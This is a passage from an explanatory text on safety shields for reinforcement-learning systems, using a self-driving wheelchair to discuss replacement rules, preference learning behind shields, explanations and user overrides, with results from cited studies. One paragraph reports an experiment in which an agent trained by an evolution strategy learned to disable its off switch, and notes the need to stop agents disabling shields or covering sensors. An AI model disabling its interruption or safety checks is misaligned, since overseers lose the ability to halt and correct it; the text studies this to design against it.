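| Left of the trolley | 4° | 2 | Yes |
| Right of the trolley | 12° | 9 | Yes |

Projection turns the chair left because that changes the steering least, and the user loses 8 points of utility. Choosing by learned preference turns it right, and the user loses 1 point. The results differ because projection considers only how close the new command is to the original, while the user's utility depends on where the command takes the chair.

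Projection protects the user's interests better when utility changes gradually with heading. If utility never changes by more than $L$ points per degree, and the nearest safe heading is $d$ degrees away, the user loses at most $Ld$ points. With $L=0.5$, the user loses at most 2 points from a 4-degree correction. This assumption fails near obstacles and junctions, where a few degrees can change which side of the trolley the chair passes or which corridor it enters.

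Projection also has an advantage when the user is steering, because the joystick position is current evidence of what the user wants, whereas the learned utility may be out of date. The correction is small enough that the user can keep steering while it is applied.

### Putting a price on interference

A designer who cares about both the size of the correction and its consequences can minimise a weighted sum over the permitted actions:

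$$\lambda\cdot\text{interference}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{lost performance}.$$

In 2019, researchers used a sum of this kind to build shields for traffic-light controllers. A designer could measure lost performance by the length of the longest queue at a junction, and interference by adding 1 point each time the shield changed the controller's command. The designer could also set a 2-point penalty for interfering again straight away, which favours short interventions. The software modelled traffic as random and the controller as an adversary that maximises the total penalty, then found the shield with the lowest worst-case average penalty.

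Those shields could overrule a harmless command just because a queue was getting long. For the wheelchair, the designer would restrict the choice to permitted actions and penalize each one by the utility the user loses.

If interference is the change in steering in degrees, turning left scores $4\lambda+8(1-\lambda)$ and turning right scores $12\lambda+(1-\lambda)$. The chair picks the lower score, so it goes right when $\lambda$ is below about 0.47 and left when it is above. At $\lambda=0.6$ it goes left, over the strip, but if the designer measures the same angles in radians, it goes right, because the interference figures are about 57 times smaller. Like the penalty on collisions, the weight depends on the units, so the designer has to test it on real cases.

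The best weight may also change during use. For example, a tired user may tolerate larger corrections in exchange for a smoother floor. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes post-shields that can adapt while the system runs, and contrasts them with an earlier design with a fixed enforcement parameter.

### How much the replacement rule matters

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, measured how much a better replacement rule can help. In their cruise-control task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, and could accelerate, hold its speed or slow down. After training an agent for 12,000 episodes, they added a post-shield and tried four ways of choosing among the safe actions when the shield intervened. They spent another 4,000 episodes optimising the replacements.

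| Shield and replacement rule | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 (+3.7%) | 11.43 (−15.3%) |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 (−5.3%) | 17.43 (+29.1%) |
| Post-shield, agent's preference | 11,493 (+1.1%) | 14.55 (+7.8%) |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 (−39.2%) | Not applicable |

Following the agent's preference was slightly worse than choosing at random. (The paper reports the change in cost as −1.1%, but its own figures show an increase.) This is probably because the agent ranked actions as if it could then continue with its own plan, when the shield might intervene again. The rule with the lowest cost also led to the most interventions, so a designer can't assume that a replacement that improves performance will also reduce interventions.

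The small differences may be partly due to the task. It had three possible actions, so blocking one left at most two, and there was often little choice of replacement. The other four tasks in the paper had only two actions, so blocking one left no choice. A wheelchair that can steer in any direction has many more possible replacements for a blocked action.

The pre-shield made a far bigger difference than any replacement rule. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent behind a pre-shield learns the best strategy available within the shield's limits. An agent trained without one may learn a strategy that relies on unsafe actions, which the shield then disrupts each time it blocks one of them. For example, a car that has learned to close the gap quickly and brake late gains little from closing it quickly once a shield makes it brake early. It would have done better to learn a different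 strategy from the start.

In another task, an agent had to keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. The pre-shielded agent learned faster, and its strategy was visibly simpler because it didn't explore the unsafe states. Pre-shielded agents generally outperformed post-shielded ones across the tasks, but the comparison of replacement rules covers only cruise control.

So for the wheelchair, a good replacement rule can't fully make up for adding the shield late. If the agent has planned its battery use and arrival time around the short route, sending it down the middle route can disrupt both. Retraining behind the shield lets the agent plan for the middle route from the start, but it also affects what the program learns about the user, which the next section covers.

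### A shield that ranks preference third

Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, built the user's preference into the shield itself. Their robot moves around a grid and learns a task value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action. The reward concerns reaching the goal, and the user's preference is a separate input that names one preferred action in each state. At every step, the system does the following:

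1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The shield lists the available actions that don't lead to an unsafe state.
3. If the proposal is on the list, the shield keeps it as the candidate. If not, the shield draws a candidate at random from the list.
4. The shield looks up the user's preferred action. If it is on the list and its task value is at least as high as the candidate's, it becomes the new candidate.
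5. If the candidate differs from the agent's proposal, the robot explains the change.
6. The robot executes the candidate, and the agent receives the new state and reward.

Angelopoulos and colleagues rank safety first, then task value, then preference, so that preferences don't constrain learning too much. This ordering gives the user less influence than thresholded priority does.

Once the agent has finished exploring and always proposes the action with the highest task value, a preferred action can replace a safe proposal only if the two are tied. Ties are common on a grid, where going north and then east is as quick as going east and then north. They would be rare for a wheelchair that measures travel time to a fraction of a second. The preference has more influence while the agent is still exploring, because the agent's proposals are often poor and easy to match.

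Oddly, step 4 also leaves it to chance whether the robot follows the user's preference after a block. Suppose three safe actions have task values of 8, 5 and 2, and the user prefers the one worth 5. If the shield blocks the agent's proposal and randomly draws one of these three as a replacement, the robot executes the preferred action unless the shield draws the one worth 8. The user therefore gets the preferred action two times out of three.

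A designer could fix both problems by comparing the preferred action with the best safe action and allowing some loss of task value. With an allowance of 3 points, the robot in this example would always execute the user's choice, and the safety check in step 2 would stay the same.

#### What the users noticed

Twenty-six people took part in the study at the University of Naples Federico II. They placed obstacles and a goal on the grid, then chose one of four preferences: pass obstacles clockwise, pass them anticlockwise, keep to the north or keep to the south. Each person experienced four versions of the robot: one used the preference, one gave explanations, one did both and one did neither. Participants stated a preference every time, even for the versions that didn't use it.

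Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood why the robot moved as it did, how well they could predict what it would do next, and how closely its behavior matched their expectations. The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score and compared the versions with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether paired ratings differ consistently in one direction.

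| Versions compared | $z$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both features against explanations only | −3.398 | <0.001 |
| Both features against neither | −3.138 | 0.002 |
| Both features against preferences only | −2.093 | 0.036 |
| Preferences only against explanations only | −2.175 | 0.030 |

The version with both features scored higher than each of the other three, and the version with only preferences scored higher than the one with only explanations. Neither of these single-feature versions differed significantly from the version with neither feature. The version with only explanations was also rated less sociable than each of the other three ($p<0.001$ in every case). The researchers suggest that people felt disregarded when the robot explained itself but ignored what they had asked for.

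Four versions allow six pairwise comparisons on each measure, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for this. Under a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by six, the results with p-values of 0.036 and 0.030 would no longer be significant. The advantage of the version with both features over the versions with explanations alone or neither feature would remain significant.

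Participants also said they would feel safer with the version that had both features than with any other, but the study measured their impressions, not accidents. The preferences were about direction of travel on a small grid, and the study didn't separate out cases where safety ruled out the preferred action. It therefore supports taking preferences into account and explaining what the robot does, but it doesn't show how people react when a shield blocks an action they want.

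### Correcting a driver early and gently

A person who is steering can feel each time the shield replaces their action. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield designed for this situation, which it calls a human-centred safety filter, and reports tests of it in a car-racing simulator.

Their safety margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. It becomes negative if the car leaves the track or hits another car. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the car will reach from state $x$ if it drives as safely as possible from now on. $Q(x,u)$ is the same figure if the car first takes action $u$, a combination of steering, throttle and braking. (This $Q$ measures safety, unlike the task value in the grid study.)

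A conventional filter leaves the driver alone until $V(x)$ reaches zero, then switches completely to the safest available action. Drivers keep their freedom for as long as possible, but the takeover is sudden and ignores what they were doing. The new filter solves this problem at each step:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u_{\text{human}}-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x,u)\ge\gamma V(x).$$

The constraint is a form of control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region. The researchers set $\gamma=0.7$, so each action can use up at most 30% of the remaining margin. A margin of 10 must still be at least 7 after the first step, 4.9 after the second and 3.4 after the third. If the estimates are correct, the margin can get close to zero but never fall below it. The permitted loss shrinks with the margin, so the filter starts making small corrections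 before the situation becomes critical.

The setting $\gamma$ also controls how the intervention feels. The researchers varied it from 0 to 0.9 with an automated driver. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more, and 0.7 gave the best balance on their combined measure.

In practice, the filter tests 2,000 points on the line between the driver's action and the action of a fallback policy trained to be as safe as possible, then executes the acceptable point closest to the driver's action. Searching the whole action space led to poor safety because the neural network that estimates $Q$ makes errors. The executed action may not be the nearest safe one, since a smaller correction could lie off the line. Because the filter relies on a learned estimate of $Q$, it also has no formal safety guarantee.

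#### The racing study

Eighty-three volunteers drove the Silverstone circuit against one opponent. The researchers assigned 29 to the new filter, 29 to the conventional one and 25 to no assistance, keeping average driving experience similar across the groups. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under the assigned condition and five more without help. The researchers told all participants that they might receive assistance in the middle session, which helped control for a placebo effect.

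| Measure | New filter against no assistance | New filter against conventional filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
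| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The new filter kept the total failure rate close to zero, significantly lower than that of unassisted drivers, mainly because the cars left the track less often. It had no clear effect on collisions, perhaps partly because the researchers didn't treat the opponent as hostile when training it. They made that choice because a filter trained to guard against the other car swerving into the driver's car at any moment would make overtaking impossible.

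The unassisted group had the highest average ratings for the driver's control and comfort. The difference from the filter group wasn't significant, but that doesn't prove Oh and colleagues' conclusion that the filter compromises neither. Their comparison with the conventional filter is stronger, because both filters used the same safety estimates and differed only in how they intervened.

The new filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of driving time against 19.7%, but it changed the driver's commands less, by 0.184 on average against 0.305. Drivers still felt more in control with it. A wheelchair designer who minimised the number of interventions, as one of the cruise-control rules does, could get rare but forceful corrections that users like less.

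The study doesn't show how people would feel after months of use. In the last session, both groups that had lost their filter drove slightly slower than the unassisted group, which may be a sign of over-reliance, although the difference wasn't significant. The simulator also didn't move, so participants couldn't feel jerks as a wheelchair user would, and they judged smoothness by sight and by the feel of the controls.

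### When no action is safe

A classical shield always has a permitted action if the chair starts in the winning region and the world matches the model. That guarantee does not apply if someone leaves a ladder in the corridor or switches the chair on at the top of a staircase.

A probabilistic shield can run out of permitted actions even when its model is correct. An action with a 1% chance of leading to a state where the lowest possible risk is 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the total risk, so the shield permits it. If the chair then reaches that state, every action exceeds the threshold. The filter of Oh and colleagues can also run out of permitted actions. Once $V(x)$ falls to −1, the constraint requires a value of at least −0.7, but the best action achieves only −1.

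The simplest replacement is a fixed fallback. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* switches to a default policy when the shield finds no safe action. For a wheelchair, the default might be to stop. A fixed default requires no calculation, so it still works when the risk model has failed. But stopping halfway across a road can be worse than continuing, so one default rarely suits every place.

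A rule that selects the least risky action, like the one in Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield, adapts to the situation, but it is only as good as the specification's definition of harm. If the specification treats all contact as equally bad, the rule will select an action that could cause a severe injury over one that is slightly more likely to cause a scrape.

Suppose someone steps in front of the wheelchair. Swerving has a 2% chance of hitting that person, while braking has a 5% chance of scraping the footrest against a wall. If the rule is to minimise the probability of a violation, the wheelchair should swerve. If the rule is to minimise the seriousness of the violation, it should brake. It should also brake if the rule is to minimise expected harm and hitting a person is more than 2.5 times as bad as scraping a wall. The rulebooks described earlier can also treat hitting a person as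 more serious than scraping a wall.

If the danger lasts for more than one step, the system needs a plan for getting out of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recovery policies, which learn to take over when the main policy is likely to enter an unsafe state. They are especially useful when recognising danger is easier than working out the best way to do the whole task. A wheelchair's recovery policy might learn to back out of a narrow passage without learning which route the user likes.

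The system can still use the preference to choose between equally safe actions. If backing up to the left is as safe as backing up to the right, the chair can back up towards the side the user prefers.

### What an explanation should contain

The robot in the Naples study gave contrastive explanations, which compare what it did with what it would otherwise have done, such as "the robot selected $x$ because if it had selected $y$...". Such explanations suit a blocked action because the user usually wants to know why the chair didn't go the other way.

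The published algorithm compares the executed action with the agent's proposal, which the user may never have seen, and gives an explanation only when the two differ. According to the paper's text, the robot explains whenever it can't follow the preference, but the algorithm gives no explanation if the agent has already proposed a safe alternative. In the wheelchair, an agent that has learned to propose the middle route would never trigger an explanation, even though the user still wants the short route. The system should compare the executed action with the user's preferred action and explain whenever the shield rules out the preferred action.

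For the wheelchair, the message could be: "The wheelchair is taking the middle route because the short route has an estimated collision risk of 1 in 250 trips, above the limit of 1 in 1,000. The middle route is your favourite of the routes within the limit." This message gives the blocked route, the harm, the estimate and the limit. It also gives a reason for the replacement, which would not be possible if the replacement were chosen at random.

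If the shield blocked the route for lack of data, the message could say that the chair has made too few trips there to estimate the risk, but it should not call the route dangerous. A user who knows the corridor may know something useful, such as that the door in the shield's model is no longer there. The message should also say whom to contact about a wrong block, or how to request an exception if the system allows one.

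A user can't read three sentences while the wheelchair is swerving. The racing simulator used on-screen arrows to show the direction and size of each correction to the steering, throttle and brakes, but not the reason for it. The researchers left out sounds, which could have distracted the driver. Both filters displayed arrows, so the study can't show how much the arrows helped. A wheelchair could show an arrow during the correction and give the reason once it has stopped or reached a clear stretch of corridor.

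## Learning preferences while the shield is active

When the shield blocks the short route and the wheelchair takes the middle one instead, the program that learns the user's preferences can record the trip incorrectly in three ways. It may assign the short route a score without evidence, treat the user's acceptance of the middle route as a sign that they like it best, or store their rating of the middle route as a rating of the short one.

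### Blocked actions leave no data

A user who never travels the short route never rates it. The program may still predict a score for it from features such as its length and number of turns. If the user tends to pick the shorter of two permitted routes, the program will probably score the short route highly. This guess is reasonable but misses anything peculiar to the route, such as a cold draught.

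Without a shield, a chair that overrates a route takes it, and the user's complaints tend to correct the score. If a shield blocks the route, the user has no chance to complain about it, so the wrong score can persist indefinitely.

The designer can fill the gap by asking about trips that nobody has to make. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* presents an algorithm called DROPJ that does this in a simulation:

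1. The software learns a simulation from recordings of past behaviour in the real world.
2. The user plays in the simulation and produces informative examples.
3. The software cuts the examples into short segments, shows them in pairs, and asks which one the user prefers and why.
4. It trains a reward model on the answers and uses that model to plan real actions.

In simulation, the user can compare routes that a shield would block, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. But a simulation learned from recordings is only reliable where recordings exist. To record the short route, an attendant could push the wheelchair along it a few times with the sensors on.

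A few answers can show which of two routes the user prefers, but it takes more to measure the gap between their scores. If the true gap is 3 points, the program needs about 22 answers to estimate it with a standard error of 1 point.

Hypothetical answers can also mislead, since a person with a sore back can't feel the bumps in a simulated corridor. The program should label these answers as hypothetical so that real experience can outweigh them if the route ever opens.

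### Accepting a replacement is not liking it best

The Bradley–Terry model extends from pairs to larger sets. If the user can choose from a set of routes $C$, the probability of picking route $a$ is

$$P(a\mid C)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_{b\in C}e^{u(b)}}.$$

When a shield is active, $C$ is $\text{Permitted}(s)$, not the full set of routes. With the wheelchair's utilities of 10, 7 and 4, this makes a large difference:

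| Routes on offer | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Middle and long | Blocked | 95.3% | 4.7% |

Over 100 trips with the short route blocked, the user takes the middle route about 95 times and the long route about 5 times. A program that treats all three routes as available will count this as 100 refusals of the short route. It will rank the middle route first, the long route second and the short route last, even though the short route is the user's favourite. The program's records will then no longer show the conflict, and the chair will avoid the short route even if someone later makes it safe.

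The error grows quickly. Suppose the program is comparing the true scores with a rival hypothesis that the short route is worth only 4. If it assumes all three routes were available, a middle-route trip has a probability of 4.7% under the true scores and 90.9% under the rival. One trip therefore shifts the odds towards the wrong hypothesis by a factor of 19, and two trips by a factor of about 370. If the program uses the permitted set, the trip has a probability of 95.3% under both hypotheses. The odds then stay the same, as they should, because the trip contains no information about the short route.

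Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of mistake in general. Their example is a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

They simulated people demonstrating paths through small grids with lava, and measured how much reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options. A shield creates the case where the robot assumes the person had a better option in addition to all the ones they really had. The average loss there was 0.23, and the median was zero. When the person also had options the robot didn't know about, the average loss rose to 2.06, and the worst was 24.7. A wheelchair user might have such an option if an attendant could push the chair.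 Each average covers only 24 simulated cases, and a few extreme results raised the second.

The designer doesn't have to guess which options the person had, because the shield has already computed the permitted routes and the program can store them with every choice. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a large set of options, since this does little harm when the person's favourite was available. That advice doesn't suit a shield, because in a conflict the favourite is unavailable by definition.

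Sometimes the chair takes the middle route without the user choosing it, and the user says nothing. If the middle route was the only option, the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the utilities are, so the user's silence is not evidence of approval. If the user could have cancelled the trip, not doing so suggests only that they prefer the middle route to staying put.

### Crediting the executed action

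Some programs learn from a rating after each trip. With a post-shield, the agent may propose the short route while the chair takes another, and the program has to assign the rating to one of the two routes.

Suppose the shield replaces the short route with the long one, which the user rates at 4. The program wrongly applies each rating to the short route it proposed, moving that route's score a tenth of the way towards the rating. The short route's score starts at 10 and falls to 9.4 after one trip. After seven trips it is 6.9, below the middle route's 7, although the user has never rated the short route.

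*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action the shield executed. In Q-learning, a common method that estimates the long-term value of each action, the update becomes

$$Q(s,\tilde a)\leftarrow Q(s,\tilde a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $\tilde a$ is the executed action, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

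Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this version of Q-learning converges to the values the actions would have if nobody modified them, which are the values a preference record needs. But the proof requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state, and it can't do that if a shield always blocks the short route. In that case, correct crediting keeps false ratings out of the short route's record without adding any true ones.

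The missing data can also distort the values of permitted actions. The maximum in $\max_b Q(s',b)$ is taken over all actions in the next state, including blocked ones whose values are guesses. The agent may therefore head for a lobby because the short route starts there, and then be stopped by the shield. A designer can avoid this by taking the maximum over permitted actions only.

Leaving the formula unchanged may be safer, though. Langlois and Everitt tested agents in a grid where a supervisor might halt them unless they first disabled an off switch. The Q-learning agent did not disable the switch because Q-learning ignored the interruptions. An agent trained with an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their total reward, learned to disable it. In another grid, the agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later moves random. The Q-learning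 agent drank the whisky, while the one trained with the evolution strategy avoided it.

An agent that ignores interventions has no reason to evade them, but it also does not plan for them. Restricting the maximum to permitted actions lets the wheelchair plan around its shield. The designer then has to make sure that the agent cannot disable the shield or cover its sensors.

#### When crediting the proposal is harmless

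*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) seems to contradict this advice. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns what happens when it proposes an action, even if the filter executes a different one. The paper proves that an optimal policy in this filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place.

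The theorem assumes a fixed filter with a threshold of zero, like a classical shield, so it doesn't directly cover the wheelchair's threshold of 0.001. On standard simulated tasks, the filtered agents had no safety violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered agents.

The two results apply to different purposes. An agent that only has to drive well can learn the value of proposing the short route, which is the value of whatever the shield executes instead. A record of the user's preferences has to store the value of actually taking that route. The wheelchair can store both values, as long as its program never overwrites the value of taking the route with the value of proposing it.

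### What happens when the shield comes off

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested how much a trained agent depends on its shield. They used a two-player version of the video game Snake, with a shield that blocked moves too likely to end in a collision. Some agents trained without a shield, some with an ordinary one, and some with an "informed" shield, which also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. The researchers then ran each agent for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

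| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward | Wins with shield | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

All the agents did about equally well with the shield on, but with it off, every agent that had trained behind a shield did worse than the one that hadn't. The unshielded agent had collided during training and learned to avoid it. An agent behind an ordinary shield never received a penalty for a dangerous move, so it could mistake the move for a good alternative.

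Penalties recovered less than half of the lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty often came several moves before any possible collision, which made it harder for the agent to connect the two.

A newer experiment found a much larger benefit from penalties. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its filter used a control barrier function, like the one in the racing simulator. One penalty grew with how far the proposed movement broke the safety constraint, and another applied to proposals far from the filter's correction. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

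| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

As in Snake, the agent trained with only a filter performed worse than the unprotected agent once the filter was removed. Adding the penalty during training raised its success rate without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%. A graded penalty may be easier to learn from than a fixed one, but this comparison doesn't prove it because the tasks and algorithms also differed.

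Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Training with the penalty alone gave a success rate of 91.9%, and the 0.8-point difference from adding the filter could be chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when the researchers added noise to the movement. The success rate was then 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

Yang, Werner and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because humanoid robots have limited computing power and noisy sensors. Their robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a runtime filter. For a wheelchair, though, the simulated agent's failure rate of more than 7% is a good reason to leave the shield on.

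Two papers from 2026 keep the filter permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to cooperate with the filter and avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter, and adds no safety term to the task reward. However, the policy can become outdated when the filter changes. If someone raises the wheelchair's threshold, the agent should be retrained with the new threshold.

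Designers who use penalties should keep them out of the learned preference. Subtracting 100 points from the short route's utility would teach the agent to stop proposing it, but it would also record that the user strongly dislikes a route they want to take.

### Letting people's ratings shape the shield

In the work described so far, the shield stayed fixed while the program learned about the user. Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead used people's ratings to adjust the shield. They argue that formal methods often restrict a robot too much because they assume a hostile environment, and that designers should aim for behaviour that people perceive as safe.

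Their shield has an adjustable parameter $\theta$, such as the minimum distance a robot keeps from people. The method, which Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, a doctoral course lecture, sets out in more detail, works as follows:

1. The software starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$.
2. An inner loop trains policies behind shields built from that distribution.
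3. An outer loop shows people examples of the resulting behaviour. They rate each one on a scale from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe".
4. The software converts each rating into a suggested value of $\theta$. A rating of "fine" leaves the current value alone, and the others suggest a stricter or looser one.
5. It updates the distribution, and the loops repeat until the distribution barely changes.

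If all the distributions are normal, the new mean is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2+n\bar x/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the old mean and variance, $\bar x$ is the average of $n$ suggested values, and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. Suppose a wheelchair starts with a minimum distance of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2. Four ratings suggest 0.8 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The old estimate and the four ratings count equally, so the new distance is 0.65 metres.

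The researchers first tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, where "unsafe" meant using the main engine at more than 85% of its power. Simulated users rated the landings, and the parameter converged to the correct limit, though more slowly when half of the feedback was random. In two studies with real people, the method produced mobile-robot policies that participants perceived as safe.

Perceived safety matters for a wheelchair, because a technically safe ride can still frighten the user. *Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction* reports a study in which 15 participants felt safer with a drone that adjusted its braking and distance limits to their ratings.

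But feeling safe, like a short trip log, is poor evidence about rare accidents. A user who took the short route 100 times would have a 67% chance of seeing no collision, and could then reasonably rate it "very safe".

A designer can use the ratings without giving up the limit by applying two separate conditions:

$$\text{Permitted}_\theta(s)=\{a:\text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\ \text{ and }\ \text{distance}(s,a)\ge\theta\}.$$

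Ratings change $\theta$ but never $\delta$. A nervous user can make the chair stay further from people, while a confident user can bring it closer only as far as the risk limit allows. If no action satisfies both the distance preference and the risk limit, as might happen in a crowded corridor, the chair should relax the distance first.

### Should one stream of feedback change both?

If the user presses a "thumbs down" button after the chair takes the middle route, the program could lower that route's score, loosen the shield, or do both.

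Using one stream for both is attractive mainly because it asks less of the user. Each trip can reveal something about comfort and safety, and people don't always separate the two. A user with a sore back may not care whether a limit on jolts counts as a preference or a safety rule. Users also know things the designer doesn't. In a simulated coffee-delivery task from Pek's lecture, a robot never succeeded without a shield because it kept getting stuck on carpets that weren't there during training. A non-expert told it never to move onto carpet, and a shield built from that advice fixed the problem.

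A thumbs down doesn't show why the user is unhappy. The user may dislike the middle route, resent the block or be in a bad mood for unrelated reasons. If every complaint about a blocked route raised the risk threshold by 10%, fifteen complaints would take it from 0.001 to above 0.004 and unblock the short route. At four trips a day, that could happen within four days without any new evidence about collisions, and it would undo the protection that thresholded priority provides.

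Changing the shield after every complaint would also make learning less stable, because the program would be learning from choices among a set of routes that keeps changing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees behind a shield as long as its corrections don't change over time.

Asking about preference and safety separately avoids much of this. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns the cost of unsafe behaviour from judgements of "safe" or "unsafe" collected between rounds of training. It uses only two labels because people are less consistent when they give numbers. The wheelchair could similarly ask "Did you like the route?" and "Did anything feel unsafe?" Asking for a reason, as DROPJ does, would help with mixed answers such as "I didn't like it because we nearly hit the door".

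None of these studies compared one stream with two, so the case for separating them rests on the argument about risk. That argument applies mainly to loosening the shield. If the user reports a near miss, the chair can tighten its limits immediately, and the worst likely result is an unnecessary detour. If the user complains that the shield is too strict, someone should repeat the diagnosis before changing the threshold.

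## Deciding what the user may override

A wheelchair user who is late for lunch may still want the short route after the assessor has confirmed that it is too risky. The shield will keep blocking the route unless the user has an override, which is a permitted way to take a blocked action or change a shield setting. Overrides range from nearly harmless ones to an off switch, and the designer has to know how much of the safety guarantee each one preserves.

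### Five rights, from weakest to strongest

| Right | What the wheelchair user can do | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten only | Set a limit below 0.001 | The designer's, or a stricter one |
| Choose among permitted actions | Take the middle or the long route | The designer's |
| Raise the threshold up to a cap | Set any limit up to, say, 0.002 | The cap, on every trip |
| Override one block after confirming | Take the short route today | The designer's on all other trips, and only the estimated risk of 0.004 on this one |
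| Switch the shield off | Anything the motors can do | None |

A user who can only tighten the shield can't push any action above the designer's limit, but can still leave the chair stuck by banning an action it needs. Suppose a user bans reversing because it frightens them. If the software only deletes "reverse" from the list of permitted actions, the chair can drive into a passage too narrow to turn in and have no permitted way out. The software should instead add the ban to the specification, count getting stuck as a violation, and repeat the backward calculation. The shield would then block the entrance to the passage.

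Letting the user choose freely among permitted actions does not reduce safety, because the designer has already accepted all of them. It also gives the user a quick remedy when the program has learned their preferences wrongly.

Some users who can raise the threshold will set it to the maximum and leave it there, so the designer should treat the cap as the real threshold. With a cap of 0.002, 100 trips could bring 0.2 expected collisions instead of 0.1, and the shield would still block the short route. A cap of 0.004 would allow that route, along with every other action up to that risk. Any increase should take effect on the next trip, since loosening a shield partway through a trip can break the limit on the whole trip.

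Overriding a single block is more precise. If the route is one decision, the user gets the short route and nothing else changes. In a system that acts continuously, one override can remove protection for more than one action. If an operator overrides the water tank's shield and opens the valve at 94 litres, the shield can't close it for three seconds, and the level may reach the limit of 100. The system has then left the winning region, so no later choice is certain to prevent a violation. Before accepting an override, the software should work out where the action could lead and tell the user how long the protection will be gone.

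With the shield off, safety depends on the user and the agent. An agent trained behind a shield can do worse without it than one that never had a shield, so an off switch is riskier in a wheelchair that drives itself than in one that returns steering to the user.

The rights are ordered by how much the user can change, which isn't always the order of how much harm follows. A user with a cap of 0.004 who takes the short route on all 1,460 trips in a year can expect 5.8 collisions, while a user who overrides the block once adds about 0.003 expected collisions.

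### What to check before granting a right

Whether the user may override the shield depends mostly on who would get hurt if the shield was right. Users can largely decide for themselves whether to risk bruised knuckles, but a child stepping out of a doorway hasn't agreed to any risk. A single collision probability combines these risks, so the designer should separate them. In an invented breakdown, the short route's probability of 0.004 might consist of 0.003 for contact with walls and doors and 0.001 for contact with another person.

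The designer also needs to know whether anyone can undo the harm. Users can learn from a mistaken override that at worst scuffs some paint, but they may not get that chance if the override leads to a fall down a staircase.

Sometimes the user knows something that is missing from the shield's model, such as that the owner took a door off its hinges last year. If there is time to check, correcting the model is better than overriding the shield, because the correction removes the block for every later trip. An override is useful until someone makes the correction. The user's confidence alone isn't enough to justify an override, because a run of trips without a collision is weak evidence about rare accidents.

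Time pressure is a reason both to allow a quick override and to limit it. If the chair stops halfway across a road, a menu with a confirmation screen is too slow, and the override has to be a movement the user would make anyway, such as pushing the joystick hard forward. But a person with half a second to decide is also likely to decide badly, and the shield may have reacted to something they haven't seen, so a quick override should also expire quickly.

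Applied to some invented cases, the criteria give different answers:

| Blocked action | Main consideration | Suitable right |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a bumpy floor | Only the user feels it, and it passes | Raise the limit on jolts up to a cap |
| Passing a door that is no longer there | The user knows the building | Override once, then correct the model |
| Taking the short route | Mostly the user's risk, partly other people's | A limited number of overrides |
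| Moving off after stopping on a road | Seconds matter | Immediate override by joystick |
| Driving towards the top of a staircase | Severe and irreversible harm | None |

### Whose risk it is

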